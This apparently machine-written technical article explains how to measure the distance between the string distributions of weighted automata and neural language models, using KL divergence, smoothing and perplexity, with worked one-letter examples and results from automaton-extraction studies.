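# Distances between the string distributions of weighted automata and neural language models

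## Distributions over strings: automata and neural language models

A string distribution assigns a non-negative probability to every finite string over an alphabet, and the probabilities sum to 1. Weighted automata and neural language models both produce such distributions. Weighted automata, which come from formal language theory, are finite-state machines. They are often small enough to draw, and many questions about them have exact answers. Neural language models are recurrent networks or transformers that predict text one token at a time, and nobody can tell what they will predict just by reading their parameters. Both kinds of model assign probabilities to the same strings, so one can ask how far apart their distributions are. People ask this to find out whether an automaton is a fair substitute for a network that is harder to interpret, or whether a network has learned a distribution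 specified in advance.

The alphabet can be any finite set of symbols, such as letters in toy examples. For a large language model, the symbols are the tokens of its vocabulary, as in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026). Automata theorists usually call a string distribution a "stochastic language".

### Automata

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) generates strings at random. It starts in some state, and at each step it either stops or emits a symbol and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, define a PFA as a weighted automaton with nonnegative weights in which the initial weights sum to 1 and, for each state, the weights of the outgoing transitions and the weight of stopping together sum to 1. PFAs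 are equivalent to hidden Markov models.

Take a PFA with two states that always starts in state 1:

| | emit a, go to 1 | emit a, go to 2 | emit b, stay put | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two paths produce the string ab. One stays in state 1 and has probability 1/4 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/64. The other moves to state 2 on the a and has probability 1/4 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 4/64. The probability of the string is the sum of its paths' probabilities, 5/64.

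Matrix multiplication computes the same sum without listing the paths, whose number can grow exponentially with the length of the string. The weights for the letter a form a matrix with rows (1/4, 1/4) and (0, 0), and those for b form a matrix with rows (1/4, 0) and (0, 1/2). Multiplying the initial row vector (1, 0) by the first matrix gives (1/4, 1/4), and multiplying that by the second gives (1/16, 1/8). These are the probabilities that the automaton has emitted ab and is in state 1 or state 2, respectively. Weighting them by the stopping probabilities 1/4 and 1/2 gives 1/64 + 4/64 = 5/64, as before.

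A weighted finite automaton (WFA) uses the same arithmetic without the conditions on the numbers. It has a vector α of initial weights, a matrix M for each symbol and a vector β of final weights, and it gives the string w₁…wₙ the value α M(w₁) … M(wₙ) β (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018, *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*). The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, so the function a WFA computes on strings may not be a distribution.

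A deterministic probabilistic automaton (PDFA) is a PFA with one starting state and at most one successor for each state and symbol. Each string therefore has at most one path, so computing its probability requires no sum over paths. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the computation as table lookup, in which one looks up each symbol's probability and the next state, then multiplies these probabilities together with the probability of stopping. The two-state example above is not a PDFA, because in state 1 the letter a can lead to two states.

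### Neural language models

After every prefix, a neural language model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability to each possible next symbol and to a special end symbol. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, times the probability of the end symbol after the last. A recurrent network computes the next-token distribution from its hidden state, a vector it updates after each symbol, while a transformer computes it from all the earlier tokens at once.

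A neural language model usually computes next-symbol probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each symbol and divides by the sum of the results. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that no string can then have probability 0. An automaton can give a string probability 0 by lacking a transition that the string requires.

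The smallest network that Chen and colleagues describe works over an alphabet with the single letter a. It gives a and the end symbol equal scores at every step, so it continues with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2. The string of n letters, written a^n, therefore has probability (1/2)^(n+1). The examples from here on use this network as model P. They compare it with model Q, which continues with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3, so that Q(a^n) = (1/3)(2/3)^n.

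| String | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| a | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| aa | 1/8 | 4/27 |
| aaa | 1/16 | 8/81 |

P and Q are both PDFAs with one state. They are also both neural language models. For example, a network computes Q if its score for the letter a is ln 2 higher than its score for the end symbol at every step. Either distribution can therefore serve as the automaton or the neural model in a comparison. The average string length is one letter under P and two under Q.

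### Prefixes, and how many predictions a model can make

An automaton assigns weights to strings, and a network assigns probabilities to next tokens. The two are connected by the prefix probability, which is the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. For a^n, it is (1/2)^n under P and (2/3)^n under Q. The probability that generation ends after a string w is the probability of w divided by its prefix probability, and the probability that the next symbol is x is the prefix probability of wx divided by that of w.

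*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives a matrix formula for the prefix probabilities of a PFA, which replaces the final vector β with (I − M)⁻¹β, where M is the sum of the matrices of all symbols. The inverse equals I + M + M² + … and so accounts for continuations of every length. In the two-state example this vector is (1, 1), so the prefix probability of ab is 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16. After ab, the automaton stops with probability (5/64)/(3/16) = 5/12, emits another b with probability 5/12, and emits an a with probability 1/6. Any PFA whose strings all end can be run as a next-token predictor in this way.

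A PDFA has at most one next-token distribution per state, so it can produce only finitely many. A recurrent network may produce unboundedly many, and according to Weiss and colleagues this is the only difference between the two. Chen and colleagues show that a single unit is enough for this. It can count the symbols so far by adding 1 at every step or, with a slightly different update, store the whole prefix as one number.

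No PDFA, however many states it has, exactly reproduces the distribution of the two-state PFA. After an a followed by n letters b, the weights of the PFA's two states are in the ratio 1 to 2^n, and it stops with probability (1/4 + 2^n/2)/(1 + 2^n). This probability is 3/8 for n = 0, 5/12 for n = 1 and 9/20 for n = 2, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without repeating a value. Svete and Cotterell state more generally that some weighted automata have no deterministic equivalent.

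In the other direction, some networks have only finitely many states. If the D hidden units of a recurrent network are binary, the network has at most 2^D hidden states, and Svete and Cotterell prove that such networks express exactly the distributions of PDFAs. A model whose prediction depends only on the last w tokens, a restriction that *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) studies, also has finitely many predictions, because there are finitely many windows of w tokens. By the same reasoning, any recurrent network on a real computer is a PDFA, since its numbers have finite precision. This fact has little practical use because the PDFA can be too large to write out. A hundred binary units, for example, allow about 10^30 states. In practice, the question is whether a small automaton can closely approximate the network's distribution.

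### Tightness

The next-token probabilities of a neural model sum to 1 after every prefix, but its string probabilities may sum to less than 1 because generation might never end. A model is tight if its finite strings have total probability 1.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of models that are tight, meaning that their finite strings have total probability 1, and of models that are not. One model over the letters a and b emits a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise emits b, after which it emits b forever. Its finite strings have total probability 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. Another example is a recurrent network that stops after t symbols with probability 1/(e^t + 1). It can stop at any step, but the stopping probability falls so fast that its finite strings have a total probability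 of only about 0.702. If the stopping probability at step t is 1/(t + 1) instead, the model is tight, although its strings have infinite average length. In general, a model is tight if and only if the stopping probabilities, each conditional on not having stopped before, add up to infinity or one of them equals 1.

For a PFA the test is easy: it is tight exactly when every state it can reach has some path to stopping. P, Q and the two-state example all pass. Du and colleagues also prove that every transformer of fixed depth is tight, as is every recurrent network whose activations are bounded. In both cases the internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text, which keeps the stopping probability above some positive constant. (The constant may be minute. The theorem promises that strings end, not that they end soon.)

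Networks with the unbounded ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to 0, have no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues build one that gives finite strings less than 15% of the probability, and prove that no algorithm can decide tightness for all networks of this kind. Training does not guarantee tightness either. They give an example of a two-layer network that is not tight but that gradient descent on the single training string *a* leaves unchanged.

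### Negative weights

Tightness fails when probability leaks away. A WFA can fail more crudely, by giving some strings a value below 0.

Spectral learning, the usual way of fitting a WFA, can produce one that assigns negative values to some strings, because no step forces the values to be non-negative. The method uses a table called a Hankel matrix, whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes. Each cell holds the value of the string formed by joining its prefix and suffix. A WFA can compute a function exactly if and only if the full, infinite table has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states needed. Spectral learning therefore fills in a finite part of the table, from data or by querying a network, reduces it to a chosen rank by singular value decomposition, and computes the weights from the result.

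In *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning*, Zhao and Poupart (2014) explain why the theoretical guarantees for spectral learning do not rule out negative probabilities. The guarantees bound the additive error, so the estimate for a string with true probability close to 0 can be negative and still fall within the bound. In their experiments with synthetic hidden Markov models, more data and a better choice of rank tended to reduce the share of negative values. They conjecture that requiring non-negative values would make the fitting problem NP-hard.

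An estimation error that looks harmless can make a fitted automaton give some strings negative values. Suppose an automaton is fitted to model P, and estimation noise leaves it with a second state, so that it gives a^n the value (1/2)^(n+1) + 0.01 · (−0.6)^n. No string is off by more than 0.01, and the values sum to about 1.006. But the noise term shrinks more slowly than the true one, and from n = 23 on every string of odd length has a negative value.

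Ayache and colleagues fitted WFAs to recurrent networks on 48 synthetic problems. In the automata with the best perplexity (a score computed from the logarithms of the probabilities), between 0 and 41% of test strings had negative values. They treat a negative value as probability 0, and argue from one real dataset that the network also assigns these strings extremely low probabilities. This treatment seems reasonable for ranking next symbols, but a score that takes logarithms then needs a further adjustment, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

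One can avoid these problems by allowing only non-negative weights, as *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) notes, or by fitting a PDFA directly, as Weiss and colleagues do. This reduces expressive power, since WFAs can represent some distributions that no PFA can. One cannot always fit an unrestricted WFA and then check that it defines a distribution, since *Rational stochastic languages* proves that this is undecidable in general. One can, however, tell from the weights whether a WFA is a PFA.

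### Which model is the reference

In most comparisons one model counts as correct. This is the reference model, and usually the test strings come from it.

When researchers extract an automaton from a network, they judge the automaton by how closely it matches the network, including the network's errors. Weiss and colleagues query a trained recurrent network to build a PDFA that imitates it, and Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to extract a WFA from a one-layer transformer. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (2019) starts from any probabilistic source model, fixes the states and transitions of a deterministic automaton, and looks for the probabilities that best fit the source.

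When researchers train a network on strings from a known automaton, they treat the automaton's distribution as the reference and any difference from it as the network's error. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses the same setup with grammars, fitting a language model to strings drawn from a known target distribution. The advantage of this setup is that the exact target distribution is available, which is never the case for natural text.

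Ayache and colleagues trained neural networks on synthetic problems from the PAutomaC competition, where a known machine generated each training set of 20,000 or 100,000 strings. They then extracted a WFA from each network, which let them compare any two of the target machine, the network and the WFA. On problems 11, 21 and 34, the network had learned its target poorly by their perplexity measure, but the WFA was close to the network. These WFAs were good copies of the networks but bad models of the targets, so a distance is not very informative unless its reference is named.

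### Whole strings or one prefix at a time

One can compare two models by the probabilities they assign to complete strings or by their next-token distributions after each prefix. Agarwal and colleagues compare probabilities over all finite strings. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* compares them over sequences of a fixed length, evaluating a next-token predictor by the distribution over sequences that it induces. Weiss and colleagues instead require the two models' next-token distributions to nearly agree after every prefix. They compare prefixes because long strings all have tiny probabilities, so a fixed tolerance on whole-string probabilities would fail to distinguish them.

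The two approaches give quite different comparisons of P and Q. After every prefix, the probability of another a is 1/2 under P and 2/3 under Q. On whole strings, this modest difference compounds. The ratio Q(a^n)/P(a^n) is (2/3)(4/3)^n, which is below 1 for the two shortest strings, about 12 at n = 10, and grows without limit.

Long strings are also rare, but less so under Q than under P. About one string in a million from P has twenty letters or more, compared with one in 3,300 from Q. Averaging over prefixes requires deciding how much weight to give a prefix like a^20. If the prefixes come from sampled strings, the choice of reference distribution determines this weight.

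## Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over strings drawn from one model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/Q(w)),

where the sum runs over all finite strings w, and strings with P(w) = 0 contribute nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of the Relative Entropy of Probabilistic Automata*, describe it as a coding cost: it is the average number of extra bits per string that one needs to encode strings from P with a code that is optimal for Q instead of P. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

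For the one-letter models P and Q, the logarithm of P(a^n)/Q(a^n) is log₂(3/2) − n log₂(4/3), or about 0.585 − 0.415n. Strings from P have one letter on average, so KL(P||Q) = 0.585 − 0.415 = 0.170 bits, which is exactly log₂(9/8). For KL(Q||P), the signs flip and strings from Q have two letters on average, which gives 0.830 − 0.585 = 0.245 bits, or log₂(32/27). Single strings can contribute negative amounts (aa contributes −0.031 bits to KL(P||Q)), but the total cannot be negative.

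### From strings to next tokens

The KL divergence over strings is also a sum of KL divergences between next-token distributions. The probability of a string is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each decision. Take the decision to put the symbol x after the prefix u. Its term, log₂(P(x|u)/Q(x|u)), occurs in every string that begins with ux. Together these strings have probability π(u)P(x|u), where π(u) is the prefix probability of u under P. If x is the end symbol, the only such string is u itself, and the same formula gives its probability. Collecting the terms prefix by prefix gives the chain rule:

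KL(P||Q) = Σ π(u) · KL(P(·|u) || Q(·|u)),

where the sum runs over all prefixes u, including the empty one.

Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, prove this decomposition by prefixes for any two language models, provided that −Σ P(w) log Q(w) is finite. They believed the result was new, but Carrasco (1997), in *Accurate computation of the relative entropy between stochastic regular grammars*, had already regrouped the sum by prefixes for deterministic automata in order to compute the divergence. The result is also a case of the textbook chain rule for KL divergence, which holds even when the divergence is infinite, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes.

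The weights π(u) do not sum to 1. They sum to the average string length plus one, which is the expected number of decisions, including the decision to stop. P makes 2 decisions per string on average and Q makes 3. The two next-token distributions are the same after every prefix, so the chain rule reduces to a multiplication:

| | Bits per decision | Expected decisions | Bits per string |
|---|---|---|---|
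| KL(P\|\|Q) | 0.085 | 2 | 0.170 |
| KL(Q\|\|P) | 0.082 | 3 | 0.245 |

KL(Q||P) is smaller than KL(P||Q) per decision but larger per string, because Q generates longer strings. A reported KL divergence is therefore ambiguous unless it is labeled as per string or per token.

The chain rule also implies that if the next-token divergence is at most ε after every prefix, the string divergence is at most ε times the expected number of decisions. However, two models with a very small string divergence can still have very different next-token distributions after rare prefixes. For example, P reaches the prefix a^20 about once in a million strings, so a next-token divergence of 10 bits there adds only 0.00001 bits to the string divergence.

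### What each direction penalises

KL(P||Q) is large when Q gives very little probability to strings that P generates often. It is much less sensitive to strings that Q generates and P does not, since these affect it only by taking probability away from other strings.

The difference matters when an automaton is too simple to match its reference. Suppose the reference model generates aa and bb with probability 0.49 each, and ab and ba with probability 0.01 each. The automaton's state does not record the first letter, so it must generate the two letters independently.

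KL(reference||automaton) is smallest, at 0.86 bits, when the automaton chooses a and b equally often in both positions. It then generates ab or ba half of the time, although the reference almost never does, and KL(automaton||reference) is 1.84 bits. The latter falls to 0.97 bits if the automaton instead chooses a about 98% of the time in both positions (or b, by symmetry). But the automaton then almost always generates aa and almost never bb, which the reference generates about half of the time, and KL(reference||automaton) rises to 4.3 bits.

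The divergence with the reference first is called forward KL, and the other is called reverse KL. Both are common in distillation, where a smaller student language model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls forward KL mode-covering, because the student is trained to match everything the teacher might generate, and reverse KL mode-seeking, because the student concentrates on one likely kind of output. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent work often reports better results with reverse KL, and that the mode-covering/mode-seeking distinction does not fully explain why.

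These labels describe tendencies. If the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences have the same minimum, 0. Reverse KL also does not always sharpen the student. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the teacher distribution becomes flat, and it then makes the student's predictions more spread out than the teacher's. The paper's experiments with large language models did not show this effect on average.

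### Which direction to use

When the network is the reference, KL(network||automaton) is the natural choice. This divergence is large if the automaton gives low probability to strings the network often generates.

When the automaton is the reference, the natural choice is KL(automaton||network), which training already minimises. *Unraveling Syntax* proves that the expected training loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the target distribution, which does not depend on the network. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, list this comparison among the main uses of KL divergence and cite two 2024 studies that used it to measure how well neural models learn probabilistic automata.

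In both cases the reference distribution is the first argument. The reverse direction, KL(automaton||network), is still a useful additional check on an extracted automaton because it shows whether the automaton generates strings to which the network assigns low probability. It cannot replace the forward direction because it is barely affected when the automaton omits strings that the network generates. If the network is P, an automaton that always generates the empty string has a reverse divergence of only 1 bit.

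KL divergences also do not combine along a chain of models. Let R be a third one-letter model, which continues with probability 4/5. Then KL(P||Q) is 0.170 bits and KL(Q||R) is 0.211 bits, but KL(P||R) is 0.644 bits, well above their sum. In comparisons like the one by Ayache and colleagues, which involve a target machine, a network and an extracted automaton, it is not enough to know that each model is close to the one before. One has to measure the divergence from target to automaton separately. (Total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of KL divergence, does not have this problem.)

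### Infinite divergence and smoothing

If P can generate a string, however rare, to which Q gives probability 0, then KL(P||Q) is infinite. For example, an automaton with 21 states can copy P exactly until it has emitted twenty letters and then always stop. Only about one in two million strings from P is longer than that, but the automaton gives those strings probability 0, so KL(P||automaton) is infinite, while KL(automaton||P) is about a millionth of a bit.

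Automata often give some strings zero probability, while softmax networks give every string a positive probability. Infinite divergence is therefore mostly a problem for KL(network||automaton), the direction one wants for extraction. KL(automaton||network) is finite for the transformers and bounded recurrent networks of the previous section. Their next-token probabilities all stay above some constant δ > 0, for the same reason that these networks are tight, so the divergence is at most log₂(1/δ) times the expected number of decisions.

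Networks can assign probabilities of exactly 0 if their output is modified. Svete and Cotterell point out that a score of minus infinity for a symbol makes its softmax probability 0. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, study the zeros that arise when an automaton restricts what a language model may generate, or when sampling keeps only the k most likely symbols. With such zeros, KL(automaton||network) can also be infinite.

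The usual remedy is to smooth the automaton by giving a small probability to symbols that had none. This is an old problem with n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. As Malagutti and colleagues explain, an n-gram model estimated from raw counts gives probability 0 to any string with an n-gram that is missing from the training data. The simplest fix is to add a constant λ to every count. With λ = 0.1, for example, counts of 6, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.735, 0.253 and 0.012.

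Malagutti and colleagues also prove that this is equivalent to adding a KL term to the training loss. The term is the divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution, and it is infinite if the model gives any symbol probability 0. The same term is commonly used to train neural networks, where it is called label smoothing.

In the example with 21 states, KL(P||automaton) is infinite, but smoothing the last state by letting it emit another a with probability ε and return to itself makes the divergence finite. The expected number of decisions in that state under P is 2^−19, so the chain rule gives a divergence of about 0.000008 bits for ε = 0.001 and 0.000017 bits for ε = 0.000001. Both values are negligible, so the choice of ε hardly matters.

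The choice of the smoothing constant ε matters much more if the network often generates symbols that the automaton lacks. Dividing ε by ten increases the divergence by 3.3 bits times the expected number of missing symbols per string. If every other string has one missing symbol, the increase is 1.7 bits, and the result reflects ε more than the automaton. One should then report ε with the divergence, and preferably also the share of the network's strings that the unsmoothed automaton rejects.

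Smoothing also makes the automaton accept strings that it may have been designed to exclude. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* gives the example of an automaton that accepts only the phrases people use to set an alarm. In such cases, one can instead keep the automaton unchanged and condition the network's distribution on the strings that the automaton accepts. The divergence then compares the two distributions over the permitted phrases and ignores everything else that the network might generate.

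### The closest automaton with a given structure

*Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (Suresh, Roark, Riley and Schogol) addresses how to choose the probabilities of a deterministic automaton with fixed states and transitions to minimise KL(source||automaton). The automaton must accept every string that the source can generate, or the divergence is infinite.

Their solution relies on expected counts. Let the source generate a string while the automaton reads it. Write γ(s, q) for the expected number of times that the source is in state s while the automaton is in state q. Then the expected number of times that the source emits the symbol x while the automaton is in state q is

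c(x, q) = Σ γ(s, q) · p(x|s),

where the sum runs over the source's states. By the chain rule, the divergence is a constant minus the sum of c(x, q) log p(x|q) over all automaton states and symbols, where p(x|q) is the automaton's probability for x in state q. The best choice is to make p(x|q) proportional to c(x, q). In other words, each state of the automaton should predict the average of what the source does when the automaton is in that state.

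The two-state PFA of the previous section makes a good test case, because no deterministic automaton reproduces it exactly. Take a deterministic automaton with two states, one for prefixes without an a and one for prefixes with at least one. The expected counts γ are:

| | PFA in state 1 | PFA in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No a so far | 4/3 | 0 |
| At least one a | 2/3 | 1 |

The PFA starts in state 1, where it emits a b and stays with probability 1/4, so the first entry is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. A quarter of these visits (1/3) lead to state 1 with an a. From there the PFA returns to state 1 with probability 1/2, which doubles the number to 2/3. State 2 receives a quarter of all visits to state 1 (1/2), and its return probability of 1/2 doubles this to 1.

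Before the first a, the automaton should copy state 1 of the PFA, with probabilities 1/2 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for stopping. After the first a, the expected count of a is 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the expected counts of b and stopping are each 2/3 · 1/4 + 1 · 1/2 = 2/3. Dividing by their total of 5/3 gives probabilities of 1/5 for a, 2/5 for b and 2/5 for stopping.

By the chain rule, the remaining divergence is about 0.044 bits per string, all of which arises after the first a. The PFA emits another a with probability 1/4 right after an a, and this probability falls with each b that follows, while the automaton always uses 1/5. No other probabilities give a lower divergence with this structure. The best single-state automaton assigns probability 1/3 each to a, b and stopping, and its divergence is 0.263 bits, so the second state removes about five sixths of the error.

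(Suresh and colleagues assume that the prefix determines the source's state, which is not true of this PFA. The counts are still correct because they add up over paths, but one has to calculate the divergence from prefixes and not from pairs of states.)

One can compute γ exactly for two deterministic automata. A recurrent network, however, may be in a different state after every prefix, so Suresh and colleagues estimate the counts from sampled strings. At each position, they add the network's whole next-token distribution to the counts of the automaton's current state, whereas ordinary training on sampled text would add only the symbol that the network emitted.

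To save space, practical n-gram automata use failure transitions. If a state has no transition for the next word, the automaton moves to a state with a shorter history and tries again. The probabilities of different states then depend on each other, so the simple formula no longer applies in general. Suresh and colleagues instead use an iterative method that converges, but not always to the best solution.

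### Experiments with LSTM language models

Suresh and colleagues published their experiments in 2019 and in extended form in 2021, before anyone tried this on large transformers. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 132 million words of English broadcast news. Its perplexity on test text was 60.5. (Lower is better.) They compared it with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. They trained the trigram model on the same text, pruned it to 2 million n-grams, and then tried to improve on it by transferring the LSTM's probabilities to an automaton of the same size. They repeated the experiment on Polish parliamentary proceedings. The table gives test perplexities, with 32 million sampled sentences wherever the method uses samples:

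| Automaton | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model trained on the original text | 144.4 | 185.5 |
| Trigram model trained on LSTM samples | 151.8 | 189.3 |
| KL fit to the LSTM, structure from the original text | 140.8 | 181.4 |
| KL fit to the LSTM, structure from LSTM samples | 143.9 | 177.0 |

The KL fit was better than the original trigram model in both languages. On the English data, one million samples were enough for this improvement if the structure came from the original text. Training a trigram model on the LSTM's output gave worse results. The gains from the KL fit were small, and the best automaton in English closed 3.6 points of an 84-point gap.

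Most of the gap seems to be due to the automaton's n-gram structure, which Suresh and colleagues also conclude is the largest cause. They fitted the 2-million-n-gram structure directly to the test text and got a perplexity of 121.1. If their method found the true optimum, no choice of probabilities can do better with that structure. When they took a trigram structure from the test text and fitted its probabilities to the LSTM, perplexity fell to 81. That figure is hard to use as a target, though, because the trigram structure had 11 million n-grams and was built from the test sentences themselves.

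All these scores are perplexities on human text, so they measure how useful the automata are as language models. They only indirectly measure how close the automata are to the LSTM, which is itself an imperfect model of the text.

The method also works when the source is itself an automaton, and then it requires no sampling. A standard pruning method removes n-grams one at a time, keeping each increase in KL divergence small. Refitting the probabilities at the end lowered perplexity from 205.7 to 198.3 for a model with 250,000 n-grams, and from 149.0 to 148.4 for one with 1.5 million. Another experiment converted a trigram model over words into a 5-gram model over characters. Fitting by KL divergence gave 1.99 bits per character, compared with 2.36 for a model trained on a million strings sampled from the same source.

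Suresh and colleagues left open how to find a good structure. Later methods learn the structure and the probabilities together. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) builds a deterministic automaton by querying a trained network for the probabilities of whole strings, and reports low errors with relatively few states. The method can recover next-symbol probabilities from these string probabilities, so it also works on models whose next-token distributions are not available.

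## Perplexity and perplexity gaps

Perplexity is the usual test score for language models. To compute it, one averages the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to a set of test strings, reverses the sign, and raises 2 to the result. For N test strings w₁, …, w_N, the per-string perplexity of Q is

2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ Q(wᵢ)).

Per-token perplexity divides the same sum by the total number of tokens, including one end symbol per string, instead of by N. A model with a per-token perplexity of 60 does as well, on average, as one that chooses among 60 equally likely tokens at every step.

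Suppose the test strings come from the one-letter model P. P gives a^n the probability (1/2)^(n+1), which costs n + 1 bits, or 2 bits on average. Q needs log₂ 3 + n log₂(3/2) bits, or 2.17 on average. P makes two decisions per string on average, so the per-token perplexities are the square roots of the per-string ones:

| | Per string | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| Ratio | 1.125 | 1.06 |

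The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity ratio, 1.125, is 0.170 bits, which is KL(P||Q). This relation holds for any two models because, on strings from P, the logarithm of the ratio is the average of log₂(P(w)/Q(w)), which converges to the KL divergence as the number of strings grows. For per-token perplexity, the logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence divided by the expected number of decisions, which gives 0.085 bits here.

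A ratio that is small per token can be large per string. If strings took 21 decisions on average instead of two, a per-token ratio of 1.06 would become a per-string ratio of 3.4. Researchers still prefer per-token values for text because per-string values become unmanageably large. A model with a perplexity of 60 per word would have a per-string perplexity of about 10^37 on twenty-word sentences.

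Per-token perplexity also depends on whether the token count includes the end symbols. Without them, the total is divided by one letter per string instead of two decisions, which gives per-token perplexities of 4 and 4.5 for P and Q. This matters for short strings but hardly at all for long documents.

Perplexity ratios are easier to interpret than perplexity differences. A KL divergence of 0.170 bits per string always gives a ratio of 1.125, but the difference is half a point if the reference model's own perplexity is 4 and 21 points if it is 168. Both reference perplexities occur among the benchmark problems below.

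### Strings from a third source

Researchers often measure both models' perplexities on human text, which comes from neither model. Let D be the distribution of the test strings. The logarithm of Q's per-string perplexity is then the entropy of D plus KL(D||Q), and the same holds for P. The entropy cancels in the ratio, which leaves

log₂(perplexity of Q / perplexity of P) = KL(D||Q) − KL(D||P),

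provided that all these terms are finite. The ratio shows which of the two models is closer to D. It can be 1 even if the models are far apart, as long as they are equally far from D.

For P and Q, a string of n letters contributes 0.585 − 0.415n to the logarithm, so the result depends only on the average length of the strings in D:

| Average length under D | Perplexity of P | Perplexity of Q | Ratio |
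|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| 1.41 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 16 | 10.1 | 0.63 |

The two models have the same perplexity on a corpus with an average string length of 1.41 letters, even though they assign different probabilities to almost every string. P's log-probability for the empty string is 0.585 bits higher than Q's, and Q's log-probability for aaaa is 1.08 bits higher than P's, but these differences cancel in the average. A perplexity gap on a corpus therefore proves that two models differ, but equal perplexities don't prove that they are the same.

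In the broadcast news experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the LSTM needed 1.2 fewer bits per word than the best automaton to encode the news. The divergence from the LSTM to the automaton could be larger or smaller than this gap. To measure it, one would compute both models' perplexities on sentences sampled from the LSTM.

### The PAutomaC score

PAutomaC was a competition in learning string distributions. Participants received training strings from 48 hidden machines and had to submit probabilities for a set of test strings. A third of the machines were PDFAs, a third were PFAs and a third were hidden Markov models. The organisers knew each machine's true probabilities and used them in the score. Li, Rabusseau and Precup (2017), in *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata*, describe it as a perplexity with the exponent

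−Σ P(w) log₂ Q(w),

where the sum runs over the test set S, P is the target machine and Q is the submitted model. Both sets of probabilities are first rescaled to sum to 1 over S.

The PAutomaC score weights strings differently from an ordinary perplexity. In a sample average, every drawn string has weight 1/N, and likely strings count for more because they are drawn more often. The organisers of PAutomaC drew strings until they had 1,000 different ones and weighted each by its probability, which gives an exact sum over part of the distribution. Applying these weights to a sample that still contained duplicates would count the probabilities twice, once in the drawing and once in the weighting.

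A partial sum can be badly misleading without the rescaling. With the original probabilities and S = {aa, aaa}, P scores 1.54 and Q scores 1.47, so Q appears to predict P's strings better than P does. With S = {empty, a}, the scores are 2 and 2.52, and their ratio of 1.26 is larger than the true ratio.

Rescaling guarantees that no model can score better than P, but it discards the total probability that a model assigns to the set. On either of these two sets, P's rescaled probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and Q's are 3/5 and 2/5. The divergence between them is only 0.014 bits, compared with 0.170 for the full distributions. A model that gave every string in S a millionth of its true probability would have a divergence of zero after rescaling.

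A few frequent strings can dominate the perplexity even on a large test set. If ten of the 1,000 strings carry 99% of the weight, a model can score well while being wrong about the other 990. This may not matter much for a competition. The organisers also ranked the teams by the largest and by the summed differences in probability, and the overall ranking stayed the same, but these measures also mostly reflect the frequent strings.

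### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

In 2018, Ayache and colleagues used the PAutomaC data and a score of this form to test how well WFAs can approximate recurrent networks. For each of the 48 problems, they trained a network with two layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler. They fitted WFAs with up to 100 states by spectral learning, using the network's values for strings built from up to 1,400 prefixes and 1,400 suffixes. They chose the prefixes and suffixes by generating random strings, without regard to the probabilities the network assigned.

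They evaluated the automata on the competition's test set of 1,000 strings, with weights from the target machine, and on 2,000 strings sampled from the network, with weights from the network. For each set, they divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's, so a ratio below 1 means the automaton did worse.

On the competition strings, the reference is the target machine, which is separate from both the network and the automaton. A ratio of 1 means that the network and the automaton are equally far from the target, and a ratio above 1 means that the automaton is closer. On the network's own strings, the reference is the network itself, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 when the probabilities are rescaled.

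| | Competition strings | Network's strings |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 9 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Problem 18 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Problem 35 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Problem 47 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| The other 43 problems listed | 0.97 to 1.05 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

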